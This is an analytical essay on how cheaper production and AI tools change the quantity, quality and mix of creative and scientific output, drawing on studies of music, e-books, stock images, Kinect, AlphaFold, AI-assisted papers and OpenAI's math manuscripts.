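The long tail usually means the many products that each have a small audience. A shop with limited shelves stocks the most popular products, while an online shop can also sell the rest. Buyers gain from the wider choice, but each added product contributes little because it is less popular than those the local shop stocks.

Cheaper production adds products that nobody would otherwise have made. The screenwriter William Goldman said of Hollywood that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. If that is also true of music, the songs a label turns down are not reliably worse than the ones it accepts, and some of them would be hits. The gain from making more products when success is unpredictable is called the random long tail.

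Suppose musicians have 30 songs ready. Three would sell 1,000 copies each, nine would sell 100 each and 18 would sell 10 each, for a total of 4,080. Labels can afford to release ten of the songs at the old cost, and a cheaper process lets them release all 30.

| How well labels predict success | Copies sold by the first ten songs | Copies added by the other 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 3,700 | 380 |
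| Partly (they pick two of the hits and four of the middling songs) | 2,440 | 1,640 |
| Not at all (average result of a random choice) | 1,360 | 2,720 |

If labels have perfect foresight, they have already released all three hits, so the extra songs add only 380 sales, the ordinary long-tail gain. The extra songs add about four times as much if labels choose with some skill, and seven times as much if they choose blindly. The example assumes that songs do not take sales from one another; if they do, the gain is smaller in every row.

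Aguiar and Waldfogel did the same calculation with real sales. From their data on digital singles in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries, they used the 2011 figures to estimate how much each song appealed to buyers. They then predicted the appeal of each new American song from things a label could have known, such as the artist's past sales, genre and age, and which label released it. The predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in success. To simulate a market in which recording and distribution had never become cheap, they removed the two-thirds of new songs with the weakest predicted appeal, about 90,000 songs.

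Listeners would have lost about $10.1 million of consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. When Aguiar and Waldfogel instead removed the two-thirds that actually sold worst, the loss was $0.5 million. The benefit to listeners from the random long tail was about 20 times the benefit from the ordinary one. The ratio was 11.6 on a wider measure that also counts sellers' revenue and costs.

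That multiple depends heavily on how well labels can predict a song's success, which Aguiar and Waldfogel had to guess from the outside. When they assumed that labels could forecast 43% of the variation in success, the multiple fell from 20 to 7.6. Real labels hear a song before deciding whether to release it, so 20 is probably too high. Knowing which label released a song captures only some of that judgement.

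The gain is also small in dollars, at $10 million, or about 0.1% of the $7 billion in American sales of recorded music in 2011. Listeners had more than two million older songs to choose from, so losing 90,000 new ones would not have hurt them much. Counting the extra songs from every year since 2000 raises the gain to about $43 million. The multiple is large partly because the ordinary long tail in music is tiny. Tracks outside the top 100,000 made up less than 5% of sales in 2011, whereas an earlier study of books that Aguiar and Waldfogel cite found that titles outside the top 100,000 made up about 40%.

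Waldfogel repeated the comparison for other media, with rougher data.

| | Share of the variation in success that could be predicted | Random long tail as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 32% | 19.8 |
| Television series | 11% | 12.9 |
| Books | 22% | 8.6 |
| Films | 57% | 3.8 |

Films have the smallest multiple, which makes sense because studios can use budgets and famous actors to predict audience size fairly well. The figure for books is the least reliable of the four because Waldfogel had only the titles that reached *USA Today*'s weekly list of 150 bestsellers, and had to assume how many of them would have existed without digital publishing.

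### Hits from independent labels

These estimates come from a model, but there is also direct evidence that the newcomers produced hits. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products* (Waldfogel, 2015) covers albums released between 1980 and 2010. Independent labels and albums sold only as downloads drove the growth in releases after 2000. Independents also released a rising share of the commercially successful albums, and more albums succeeded without much traditional radio play.

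Aguiar and Waldfogel treat independents' hits as evidence that labels cannot predict success. The major labels can usually sign the most promising artists, so if they knew which ones would sell, they would have all the hits. Another possible explanation is that file sharing, which cut the majors' revenue in the same years, led them to sign fewer artists, and independents picked up some hits that the majors would once have spotted. Cheap recording reached every musician at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to help separate the two explanations.

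The evidence is mixed on whether sales spread out more evenly. Waldfogel found that the top albums took a smaller share of sales as the number of releases grew. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016) found that digital sales in 17 countries were becoming more concentrated, even as independents and new artists took more of the top places. Both results could be right, because the second study covers single downloads rather than albums, over a shorter and later period.

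The quality of popular music does not seem to have declined. NBER's *Copyright Protection and the Quality of Recorded Music Since Napster* summarises three indexes that Waldfogel built, one of them based on records that earned gold or platinum sales awards. That index rises sharply after 1999, the others show a similar pattern, and the independents' share of successful albums grows. Nobody can observe how good the music would have been if revenue had not fallen. These findings are mainly about who made the hits and give little information on whether musicians moved into new styles.

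### Self-publishing on the Kindle

Authors got a similar opportunity a few years after musicians. Desktop publishing had made pages cheap to produce but hadn't put books in shops. In November 2007, Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader and a self-publishing service, which together let any author offer a book to millions of readers without printing a copy or persuading a publisher.

Waldfogel reports that more than a tenth of the books on *USA Today*'s weekly bestseller lists in 2012 had started out self-published. In romance, the share was over 40%. Cheap distribution had therefore changed who wrote the most popular books, as it had changed who made the most popular records, though people were still writing the books and songs themselves.

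### Three things AI could do to books

A language model changes the writing as well as its cost. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) describe three possible results in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. People might write more books of the same quality, the same number of worse books, or more books that are worse on average. By quality they mean whatever makes people buy and read a book, which may not be what critics admire.

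The table shows all three for a category that used to have 1,000 new books a month. Each book gets a score, and the scores form a bell curve with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so about two-thirds of books score between 400 and 600. "Worse" books average 450 with the same spread.

| | Before | 3,000 books, same quality | 1,000 books, worse | 3,000 books, worse on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
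| Average score | 500 | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| 10th-best book | 733 | 771 | 683 | 721 |
| 100th-best book | 628 | 683 | 578 | 633 |
| 500th-best book | 500 | 597 | 450 | 547 |

In the last column, the average book is 50 points worse, but the hundredth-best is slightly better than before and the five-hundredth-best is much better. A reader who never looks beyond the best few hundred might be better off. But the tenth-best book is worse. High scores are rare on a bell curve, so tripling the number of books raises the tenth-best by only 38 points, which doesn't offset the fall in the average. At rank 500, tripling adds 97 points.

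### Three times as many new e-books

Reimers and Waldfogel needed a count of new books to find out which of these had happened. American copyright registrations have not surged, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifying numbers that publishers buy for their titles, fell between 2023 and 2024. But many self-published authors neither register a copyright nor get an ISBN, so the economists searched Amazon's store for English-language e-books by category and month of publication. New titles numbered about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 a month in late 2025.

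The mix of subjects changed a great deal. These figures compare the busiest month of 2025 with the busiest month of 2022.

| Category | Growth in monthly releases |
|---|---|
| Travel | 9.1-fold |
| Sports and outdoors | 6.9-fold |
| Self-help | 5.3-fold |
| Computers and technology | 4.5-fold |
| Romance | 3.1-fold |
| Literature and fiction | 1.3-fold |
| Education and teaching | 0.9-fold |

To see how much of this came from AI, Reimers and Waldfogel took the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books, chosen at random within categories and months, and ran them through a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged almost no AI text in books from before 2023. The share of new books with AI text rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The categories that grew fastest tended to have the most AI text. Travel had the most, and comics and graphic novels had the least.

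A simple check supports the detector. If people had kept writing books without AI at the 2022 rate, and every additional book used AI, two-thirds of new books would use AI once monthly output had tripled, which is close to what the detector found. The detector could still miss a book whose author wrote the opening and left the rest to a language model.

### Which books got better

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of readers who had rated each book, adjusted for how long it had been on sale, as a proxy for sales. This measure was closely related to sales estimates for an earlier set of e-books. Books with AI text drew 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. They also had worse sales ranks and lower average star ratings.

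Average use of new books fell after 2022, most sharply in the categories where releases grew fastest. The economists compared growth in releases across categories with the use of the book at the same rank in each, such as the hundredth most-used book of the month. More releases made no detectable difference to use of the top 200 books in each category, but increased use further down. Beyond rank 600, a category with 10% more releases had about 12% more ratings for the book at a given rank.

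The number of books on Amazon grew and their average quality fell, but unlike in the bell-curve example, the top titles did not get worse. The number of books without AI text stayed about the same, as did their use, so the AI books added to the existing supply rather than replacing part of it. Adding books to a list can't lower the quality of its tenth-best title, although it may make that title harder to find.

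Books with AI text have drawn far fewer ratings than other books, mostly because newer and less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, economics and American travel. More than 40% of the books by people who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% for established authors. Among established authors, those who used AI most had previously been the least successful. In 2023, books with AI text drew 89% fewer ratings than other books in these categories, but about 35% fewer when the economists compared books by the same author.

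Some of the newcomers write faster than anyone could alone. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel found that each year's tenth most prolific author in the same eight categories published about 20 books a year until 2022, and more than 100 in 2025. One author had 456 titles, which had received 37 ratings in total.

### A shrinking estimate of the gain

In that January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. In a later version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they describe the gain as modest.

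The main change in the May version was the AI detector. The January version had no way to identify which books contained AI text, so it estimated the gain from the whole increase in releases and projected it forward to a time when the market had settled. The May version compared all of each year's new books with the same list minus the AI books. By that measure, AI books raised the consumer surplus from new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

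The 7% gain covers only one year's releases, so it is smaller when measured against everything people get from books, including older ones. The 2025 figure also depends on how readily readers swap one book for another. It falls to 3.2% if they do so very easily and rises to 9.8% if they are choosier. Tripling the number of new books has brought readers a small benefit under any of these assumptions.

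NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the same research, separates the effect of the number of books from the effect of their quality. If people had published as many books as before, but of the lower quality seen since 2022, consumer surplus would have fallen by 13%. Because releases increased, it instead rose by roughly 5%. At the peak rate of publication, three times the old rate, the gain would be roughly 10%.

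### Genre fiction and its sales

Ratings show whether people read a book but not what it earned. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) uses daily sales records from a large publisher. The researchers also checked for AI-generated writing in the full text of 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers, fantasies and other genre novels that came out between January 2023 and March 2026.

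Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the books but only 12% of copies sold and 11% of revenue up to 90 days after publication. They made up 10% of the best-selling 5%. Of the 385 authors who kept using AI after their first use, 287 published more books a month than before. A few did very well, including one pen name that brought in $1.7 million from eight titles.

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per title fell by more than half. These multiples exaggerate the change because the sample contains no books from before 2023. In the first quarter, only three months of releases were on sale. Even if the same number of novels had come out every quarter, the catalogue would have been 13 times as large by the end. Older books usually sell slowly, so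 some of the fall in revenue per title would have happened without AI.

Comparing books over their first 90 days on sale, including any advance orders, is fairer. By that measure, average revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of the eight genres. For books with no AI text it fell in seven of eight, so poorly selling AI novels can't be the only cause of the decline.

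The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI spread latest and least and revenue per book without AI text rose by 35%. Books without any AI text held 88% of the top 25 places among the sampled novels in the months and genres with the least AI, and 63% in those with the most. The contrast between books with and without AI text was also weaker in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow as many books as they like. Within the subscription, cheap AI novels compete with other books for the same reading time.

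Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, and the pattern is consistent with that. But the pattern comes from only eight genres, and fantasy may have done well because readers' tastes moved towards it. The fall in revenue per book is better evidence than a count of top places, which exaggerates the harm to human writers because AI novels would take more places wherever there are more of them.

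That fall is harder to reconcile with Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that readers use books without AI text as much as before. Their study includes every kind of e-book on Amazon, from textbooks to novels by famous authors, while the study that found the fall covers only self-published genre fiction, where many readers want a familiar plot and will take the next book that offers one. Authors of such fiction are the most likely to lose income to AI, and an average across all e-books could easily hide their losses.

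### Stock images and fan art

The evidence that AI pushes out human work is clearer for pictures. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made photographs and drawings that companies buy for advertisements and websites. AI tools brought in new sellers and more variety, while the output of images made without AI fell sharply.

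Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found something similar on Pixiv, a site where people post anime-style drawings. Illustrators cut their output most if they drew characters that had attracted many AI images, such as those from Pokémon. Those more exposed to AI also stopped using the labels that AI images tended to carry, and began drawing characters from a wider range of series. The tool changed the mix of what people drew by hand, as well as adding AI images to the site.

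Authors have not cut back in the same way. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, people who were publishing before 2022 have released more books since 2024, while their output without AI has held steady. The difference is probably in what buyers want. A company that needs a picture of two people shaking hands has little reason to care who made it, so an AI image will do. Many readers wait for the next book by an author they like, and a stranger's novel is a poor replacement. If so, writers of interchangeable genre fiction are in much the same position as stock photographers, which fits the fall in their revenue.

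### Why the top changed more in music

By 2010, independents accounted for a growing share of successful albums. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, more books were being published, but the top 200 in a category were not detectably better. One reason for the difference is that the tools removed different obstacles. Cheap recording and online distribution let people sell music they could already make. The Kindle had removed that obstacle for books in 2007, so unknown authors with good manuscripts had already had 15 years to publish them. The main remaining obstacle was writing the book, so AI mostly helped people who could not or would not write one themselves.

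Another reason is that the random long tail needs quality to vary. Musicians who recorded at home varied as much as those with contracts. If language models write most books to a similar modest standard, the extra books will include few hits, so the middle of the market could grow while the top stays the same. If 2,000 AI books with an average score of 450 and half the spread are added to the earlier 1,000 books, which average 500, the tenth-best AI book scores about 579, and more than 200 of the original books score higher.

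The AI novels that sell well also seem less original. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases from existing books, defined as those found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large snapshot of the web. Among the top sellers, novels with a lot of AI text contained more of these phrases than novels with none, and the ones that earned most contained the most.

The comparison could look different in a few years. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the shortfall in ratings for AI books shrank from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025 in the eight categories they studied. It also shrank among books by the same author. Authors who had already written several AI books did not do significantly better with the next one, so better models are a more likely cause than practice.

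The top of the genre fiction rankings may already be changing. By the second quarter of 2026, novels with some AI text held about 40% of the top 25 places in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, up from almost none in early 2023. This is consistent with the finding about the top 200, because AI books can displace other books without making the best books any better. In that case, readers gain little and the displaced authors lose.

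AI novels may also have a harder time moving from Amazon to the wider market than self-published novels once did. Hachette, one of the largest publishers, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an outside analysis found that AI had written most of it. Hundreds of authors and other book people have signed an open letter asking publishers never to release books created by machines. Amazon asks authors to declare AI-generated text but does not tell buyers, so AI novels compete there on the same terms as others.

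## Research tools: which questions scientists ask

Scientists choose their questions more freely than novelists using language models, who usually write in genres that readers already buy. A tool that speeds up one step of research can therefore also change what scientists study. This change is easier to measure than it was for accountants or small publishers, because scientists publish a title, abstract and references for nearly everything they finish. Studies of a game sensor and of a program that predicts protein shapes found scientists taking up new subjects. But a study of AI across the natural sciences found that papers using it covered a narrower range of topics than other papers.

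### A game sensor in the laboratory

Microsoft launched Kinect in November 2010 as a $150 add-on for its Xbox 360 console. The sensor tracked players in three dimensions so they could play without a controller. Adafruit, which makes electronics kits, offered $1,000 to the first person to publish software that let other devices read the sensor. Microsoft responded by warning that it would work with law enforcement, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox, won it within a week, and Microsoft soon dropped its objections.

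Before Kinect, engineers who wanted a computer to follow moving people used ordinary cameras, or depth cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000. They also had to write their own programs to clean up the images and calculate distances, and Kinect did most of that work for them. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, compared what computer scientists and electrical engineers published in the four years before Kinect's launch and the four years after it. Nobody in the field had expected Kinect, so researchers couldn't have changed direction in anticipation.

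The study divides Kinect researchers into 12,549 incumbents, who had published on motion sensing before the launch, and 9,590 newcomers, who first did so afterwards. Furman and Teodoridis matched both groups with researchers outside motion sensing who had similar records before 2011, including output in each year, number of co-authors and spread of subjects. For newcomers, they also matched on how closely co-authorship linked a person to the motion-sensing field.

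To measure diversity, they ran an algorithm on each year's abstracts. The algorithm groups words that tend to appear together into about 50 topics and estimates how likely each abstract is to belong to each one. They then counted the topics each researcher's papers fell under each year. Unlike official subject categories, topics found this way can change as a field changes, and authors can't influence them by choosing fashionable keywords. The table gives the increases relative to the matched researchers.

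| | Incumbents | Newcomers | Newcomers, leaving out motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 9% | 65% | 36% |
| Topics a year, counting repeats | 8% | 65% | 36% |
| Different topics a year | 5% | 43% | 21% |

One newcomer who had worked on sound waves began detecting seizures in infants from sound and video together. An incumbent adapted image-recognition methods to diagnose malaria.

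The figures for newcomers are probably too high, because Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers by what they did after the launch. Researchers who would have expanded into several new areas anyway were more likely to publish on motion sensing and so count as newcomers. Matching on earlier records can't remove that bias. Incumbents were defined by their work before Kinect existed, so their gain of 5 to 8% is the safer estimate.

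Even that gain in topics covered per year seems to come mainly from researchers with Kinect writing more papers, each about as broad as anyone else's. Dividing Furman and Teodoridis's average topic counts by their average paper counts gives about 3.4 topics per paper for newcomers before Kinect and 3.9 after it, compared with 3.4 and 3.8 for the matched researchers. Incumbents and their matches also differ very little.

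Figures for the whole field are better evidence that the mix of research changed. Among people publishing in the database for the first time, the share with a motion-sensing paper in their first year rose from 1.0% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014. Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that cheaper cameras and the publicity around Kinect may explain part of this rise. The rise also means that many people were moving into the same subject. If an archaeologist, a physiotherapist and a roboticist all take up motion sensing, each works on a wider range of subjects than before, but their work has more in common.

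### AlphaFold and the proteins nobody had solved

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, which fold into shapes that determine what the proteins do in a cell. Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. By 2021 laboratories had solved around 130,000 structures, less than 0.1% of known proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids, often almost as accurately as an experiment. In July 2021 the company released the program and 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later it had predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

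Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that laboratories kept depositing structures in the field's public archive at the same rate, or slightly faster, which suggests that predictions did not simply replace experiments. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so a backlog of earlier work doesn't fully explain the result.

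Experiments still provide information that predictions lack. AlphaFold misplaces about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it is most confident about, and it usually predicts a protein's default shape rather than its shape when a drug is bound to it. Hill and Stein add that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

The laboratories changed which proteins they worked on. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) classes a structure as novel if nobody had previously deposited a protein with a similar sequence. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. The total number of structures barely changed.

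In their figures, structures from papers that cite AlphaFold fit the experimental data worse than others. These structures also started from blurrier data, and the difference disappears among structures with equally sharp data. The worse fit reflects a change in the mix, with scientists using AlphaFold on harder proteins, rather than careless work.

Laboratories reopened after the pandemic in the same years, which could account for part of the change in trend. But Sun and colleagues found no such change among papers that did not cite AlphaFold, or among proteins for which its predictions were poor.

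### Research that uses the structures

Most biologists use protein structures that others have solved and never solve one themselves. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's prediction for a neglected sperm protein suggested that three proteins on the sperm work together in this recognition, and the team's experiments confirmed it.

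Hill and Stein tested whether many biologists had made such moves by comparing proteins that already had a structure, about which AlphaFold gave little new information, with proteins that did not. They took about 547,000 proteins from a database whose curators link each one to the important papers about it. About 8% already had a laboratory structure and formed the comparison group. The other 92% got their first structure in 2021.

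The solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each as the unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared percentage growth instead of counts. If studies of solved proteins grow by 10% and studies of unsolved ones by 34%, the estimated effect is 1.34 divided by 1.10, or a 22% relative rise for the unsolved proteins.

Before 2021 the two groups grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, depending on how Hill and Stein counted papers that covered more than one protein. By 2024 the gap was 35 to 40%. When they also counted a protein as solved if a distant relative had a solved structure, the average effect was smaller, at 7 to 17%.

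Their figures imply that unsolved proteins attracted between 39% and 56% of the papers before AlphaFold, because there were so many of them. A relative gain of 40% would add about 8 points to that share. That is a real change in the mix, but each well-studied protein still gets far more attention than each unsolved one.

The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that scientists were using the predictions. Only about 2% of protein papers in 2024 cited AlphaFold, and among papers on unsolved proteins the share was at most 3%. If AlphaFold caused a rise of 35 to 40%, more than a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins would not exist without it. The papers that cite AlphaFold are too few to account for that many, so most of the extra papers would have to have used the predictions without citing them, or followed up work that used them. That is possible, because scientists often fail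 to cite their tools.

A second comparison makes an unrelated cause less likely. Sun and colleagues used a different collection of papers to compare biologists who use protein structures with others who write about genes but don't use structures. The two groups changed in parallel until 2020. By 2025, the share of papers about genes without a known structure was 5.2 percentage points higher among the structure users than it would have been if the earlier gap between the groups had stayed the same.

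Drug development hasn't followed so far. An early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no relative increase in published tests on the newly predicted proteins. The estimate is imprecise because only 1% of the proteins in the database had any such tests between 2017 and 2024, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

The reason is probably that chemists need more than a protein's structure to design a drug. Before they designed the first drugs against HIV's protease, biologists had shown that the virus could not multiply without that protein. Nobody has yet done that work for most of the newly predicted proteins, and it is now the bottleneck. Hill and Stein found that papers linking these proteins to disease have increased, which suggests that scientists have started on it. A lack of promising proteins is a less likely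 explanation, since approved drugs target only about 15% of the 4,500 or so proteins that might respond to one.

### Papers that use AI across the sciences

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, covers AI in general. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts, and it flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75%. Most of these used older kinds of machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples, rather than chatbots.

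Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of the gap arises because anyone with at least one paper that used AI counted as a user. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26% chance of being counted as a user and one with three papers a 3% chance, even if AI helped neither of them. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained among scientists with similar early careers, but this comparison does not account for differences that developed later.

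To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that turns each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates that place papers with similar content close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and measured the distance from the centre of the group to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times, did the same for papers without AI, and compared the medians. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers.

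The range is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper, so a single paper can change it. If 999 papers lie within 10 units of the centre and one lies 14 away, the range is 14, and without that paper it is at most 10. Repeated sampling makes the result more stable, and a separate measure of how evenly papers spread across topics was also lower for AI papers. But AI papers also share vocabulary, such as "neural network", which may place a paper on earthquakes nearer to one on tumours than their subjects justify.

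According to the study's abstract, AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but the study compares papers that use AI with papers that don't, rather than science before and after AI. Any group of papers chosen by method, such as all those using electron microscopes, would probably cover a narrower range of topics than the rest. If biologists published 50 AI papers on proteins on top of their existing work, those papers would cover a narrow range, but biology as a whole would still cover as many topics as before. The range of science would shrink only if scientists dropped other topics to write AI papers, and testing that would require following the same scientists or fields over time.

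The finding on engagement has a similar problem. Hao and colleagues measured how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite one another. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, and if nine pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers that cite AI work, which they interpret as crowding, with many teams working on a popular problem and ignoring one another. But they also found that papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.5% wider range of topics than those citing other papers, which could also explain lower engagement. A new method for reading images may attract citations from dermatologists and astronomers, who have little reason to cite each other.

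These comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than the two earlier studies. Scientists did not choose which proteins had a structure in 2021 with AlphaFold in mind, and the Kinect incumbents had chosen their field before the sensor existed. In Hao and colleagues' data, scientists decide whether to use AI and what to use it on, so anything that influences the decision can look like an effect of AI. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully identify what caused what. They also found that scientists used AI more on topics with more available data, and that AI use had almost no relation to how popular, influential or well funded a topic was.

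### Where a tool helps most

Sun and colleagues offer a model that could explain both the broadening and the narrowing. In it, a scientist who can take on only one project compares projects by the chance of success times the value of the discovery, minus the cost. A tool raises the chance of success more for some projects than for others, and scientists move towards the projects where it helps most.

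Suppose a discovery about a familiar protein is worth 10, and both projects cost the same. The last column shows how much a discovery about a neglected protein must be worth for the scientist to choose that project instead.

| | Chance of success, familiar protein | Chance of success, neglected protein | Value needed to choose the neglected protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 20% | 40 |
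| Tool that helps most where data are plentiful | 95% | 21% | 45 |
| Tool that helps most where data are missing | 85% | 40% | 21 |

The tool in the second row makes the neglected protein slightly easier to study, but it still drives scientists away from that protein because it makes the familiar one easier by more. A tool's effect on what scientists study therefore depends on how its gains are distributed. Like every machine-learning program, AlphaFold learned from existing data, but it also works on proteins that resemble nothing in the archive of known structures.

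AlphaFold made molecular replacement, a standard step in working out a structure from X-ray images, much more useful for unfamiliar proteins. The method uses the known structure of a similar protein as a starting point, so before 2021 it mainly helped with proteins that had well-studied relatives. Hill and Stein found that scientists used it for over 90% of structures with close relatives in the archive, but just under half of those with none. Once AlphaFold's predictions could also serve as starting points, use of the method rose by 21 percentage points among proteins without relatives and by only five to seven among those with close ones.

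The results also fit the model when proteins are split by AlphaFold's confidence in its predictions. The novel share stopped falling only among proteins with high-confidence predictions. So AlphaFold drew scientists to the neglected proteins it could predict, but did little for neglected proteins that were hard to predict.

Kinect fits the model only in part. It produced new measurements of anything that moved indoors and did not depend on existing data, so the model would predict research to spread into new subjects. But Furman and Teodoridis measured whether topics were new to each researcher, not whether other people had neglected them.

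The general AI results fit the idea that AI draws scientists toward questions with plentiful data, since machine learning needs many examples and the AI papers cluster where examples are plentiful. But the papers would cluster the same way if AI were useless for questions with little data and had drawn nobody away from them.

### Language models and the cost of writing up

Language models make it easier to write papers, a step that every scientist shares. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to June 2024. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate which papers had been drafted with a language model, and compared authors before and after their first such paper with similar authors who had none. Users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, the main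 site for physics, mathematics and computer science. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science and law).

These estimates are probably somewhat high. An author counts as a user only from the month of a paper, so the starting point tends to fall in a productive period. People with several drafts to finish also have more reason to try the tool.

Writing takes up a larger part of a project for someone working in a second language, so tools that make writing easier should help that person more. Consistent with this, output rose by 43 to 89%, depending on the archive, for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 24 to 46% for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are a rough guide to first language, but the gap suggests that language models are changing who writes scientific papers as well as how many are written.

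Language models have also made good prose a worse guide to quality. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of writing by the length of its sentences and words. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference. If editors can't use the writing as a quick filter, they may rely more on an author's reputation and university, which would undo some of the gains of scholars outside the English-speaking world.

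Language models don't seem to have narrowed what scientists read. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visits to arXiv from Bing and Google before and after the change. Bing's users began opening books 26% more often, and they also opened newer and less-cited papers. This comparison is stronger than the one between authors because Microsoft made the change, not the readers. But reading more widely doesn't necessarily lead scientists to study new questions, and the study did not measure the topics of the users' own papers.

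An archive that received more papers than its moderators could check might limit how many each person may submit. This would change the kinds of papers submitted as well as the number. Under a limit of two papers a month, a scientist with five short papers ready would have to hold some back or combine them, so scientists would have less reason to split one project into several papers. The limit would not affect people who submit one paper a month, however thin, and co-authors could get around it by taking turns submitting.

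### Who chose the 4,000 problems?

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results that solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results took an average of about three hours of computing.

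Mathematicians had posed the problems, and OpenAI chose which ones to try. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of manuscripts answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each success required about 32 hours of computing, far less than the months a mathematician might spend on one problem.

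OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, covers ten long-standing questions of wide interest in areas such as high-dimensional geometry and cryptography, and puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. At that price it makes sense to try problems that no specialist thought worth the time. A larger batch of 4,000 can include obscure problems as well as famous ones, and the obscure ones are the marginal projects. Like AlphaFold, the model lowers the cost of working on neglected questions.

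But someone must first write the question down clearly. According to Quanta Magazine, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the most sensible version of each. Bloom hoped that clearing up the obscure ones would leave a core of interesting, difficult problems. When mathematicians define a new object or ask a question nobody has thought of, a company has nothing to put on a list until they have finished.

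Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a still narrower list, a collection of open problems for testing AI systems. Working mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board judges how notable they are, but the collection includes only those whose solutions a computer can check. This restriction makes sense for a test because nobody has to read every proof. It also steers AI towards questions with checkable answers, much as large data sets steer machine learning in biology.

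The 372 results alone can't show which kinds of mathematics AI is best at. If half of the 4,000 problems were about combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and the model solved 9% in every field, half of the results would be about combinatorics too. That would reflect OpenAI's choice of problems, not the model's strengths. Separating the two would require a count of all 4,000 problems by field.

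## Software since AI coding tools

Programmers keep much fuller records than mathematicians of what they attempt. Many of them work on GitHub, a website that stores programs and logs every change. Economists can use it to count the code a developer writes, the projects she works on and the versions she publishes, before and after she starts using an AI tool. App stores count how many people download the result. These records are very good for measuring how much software gets built but much weaker for measuring what kind, because they seldom cover what a program is for and mostly leave out software that people write for themselves or their employers.

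### Three generations of tool

GitHub Copilot, the first AI coding tool to spread widely, came out in June 2022. It suggested the next few lines as a developer typed, and she accepted or rejected each suggestion.

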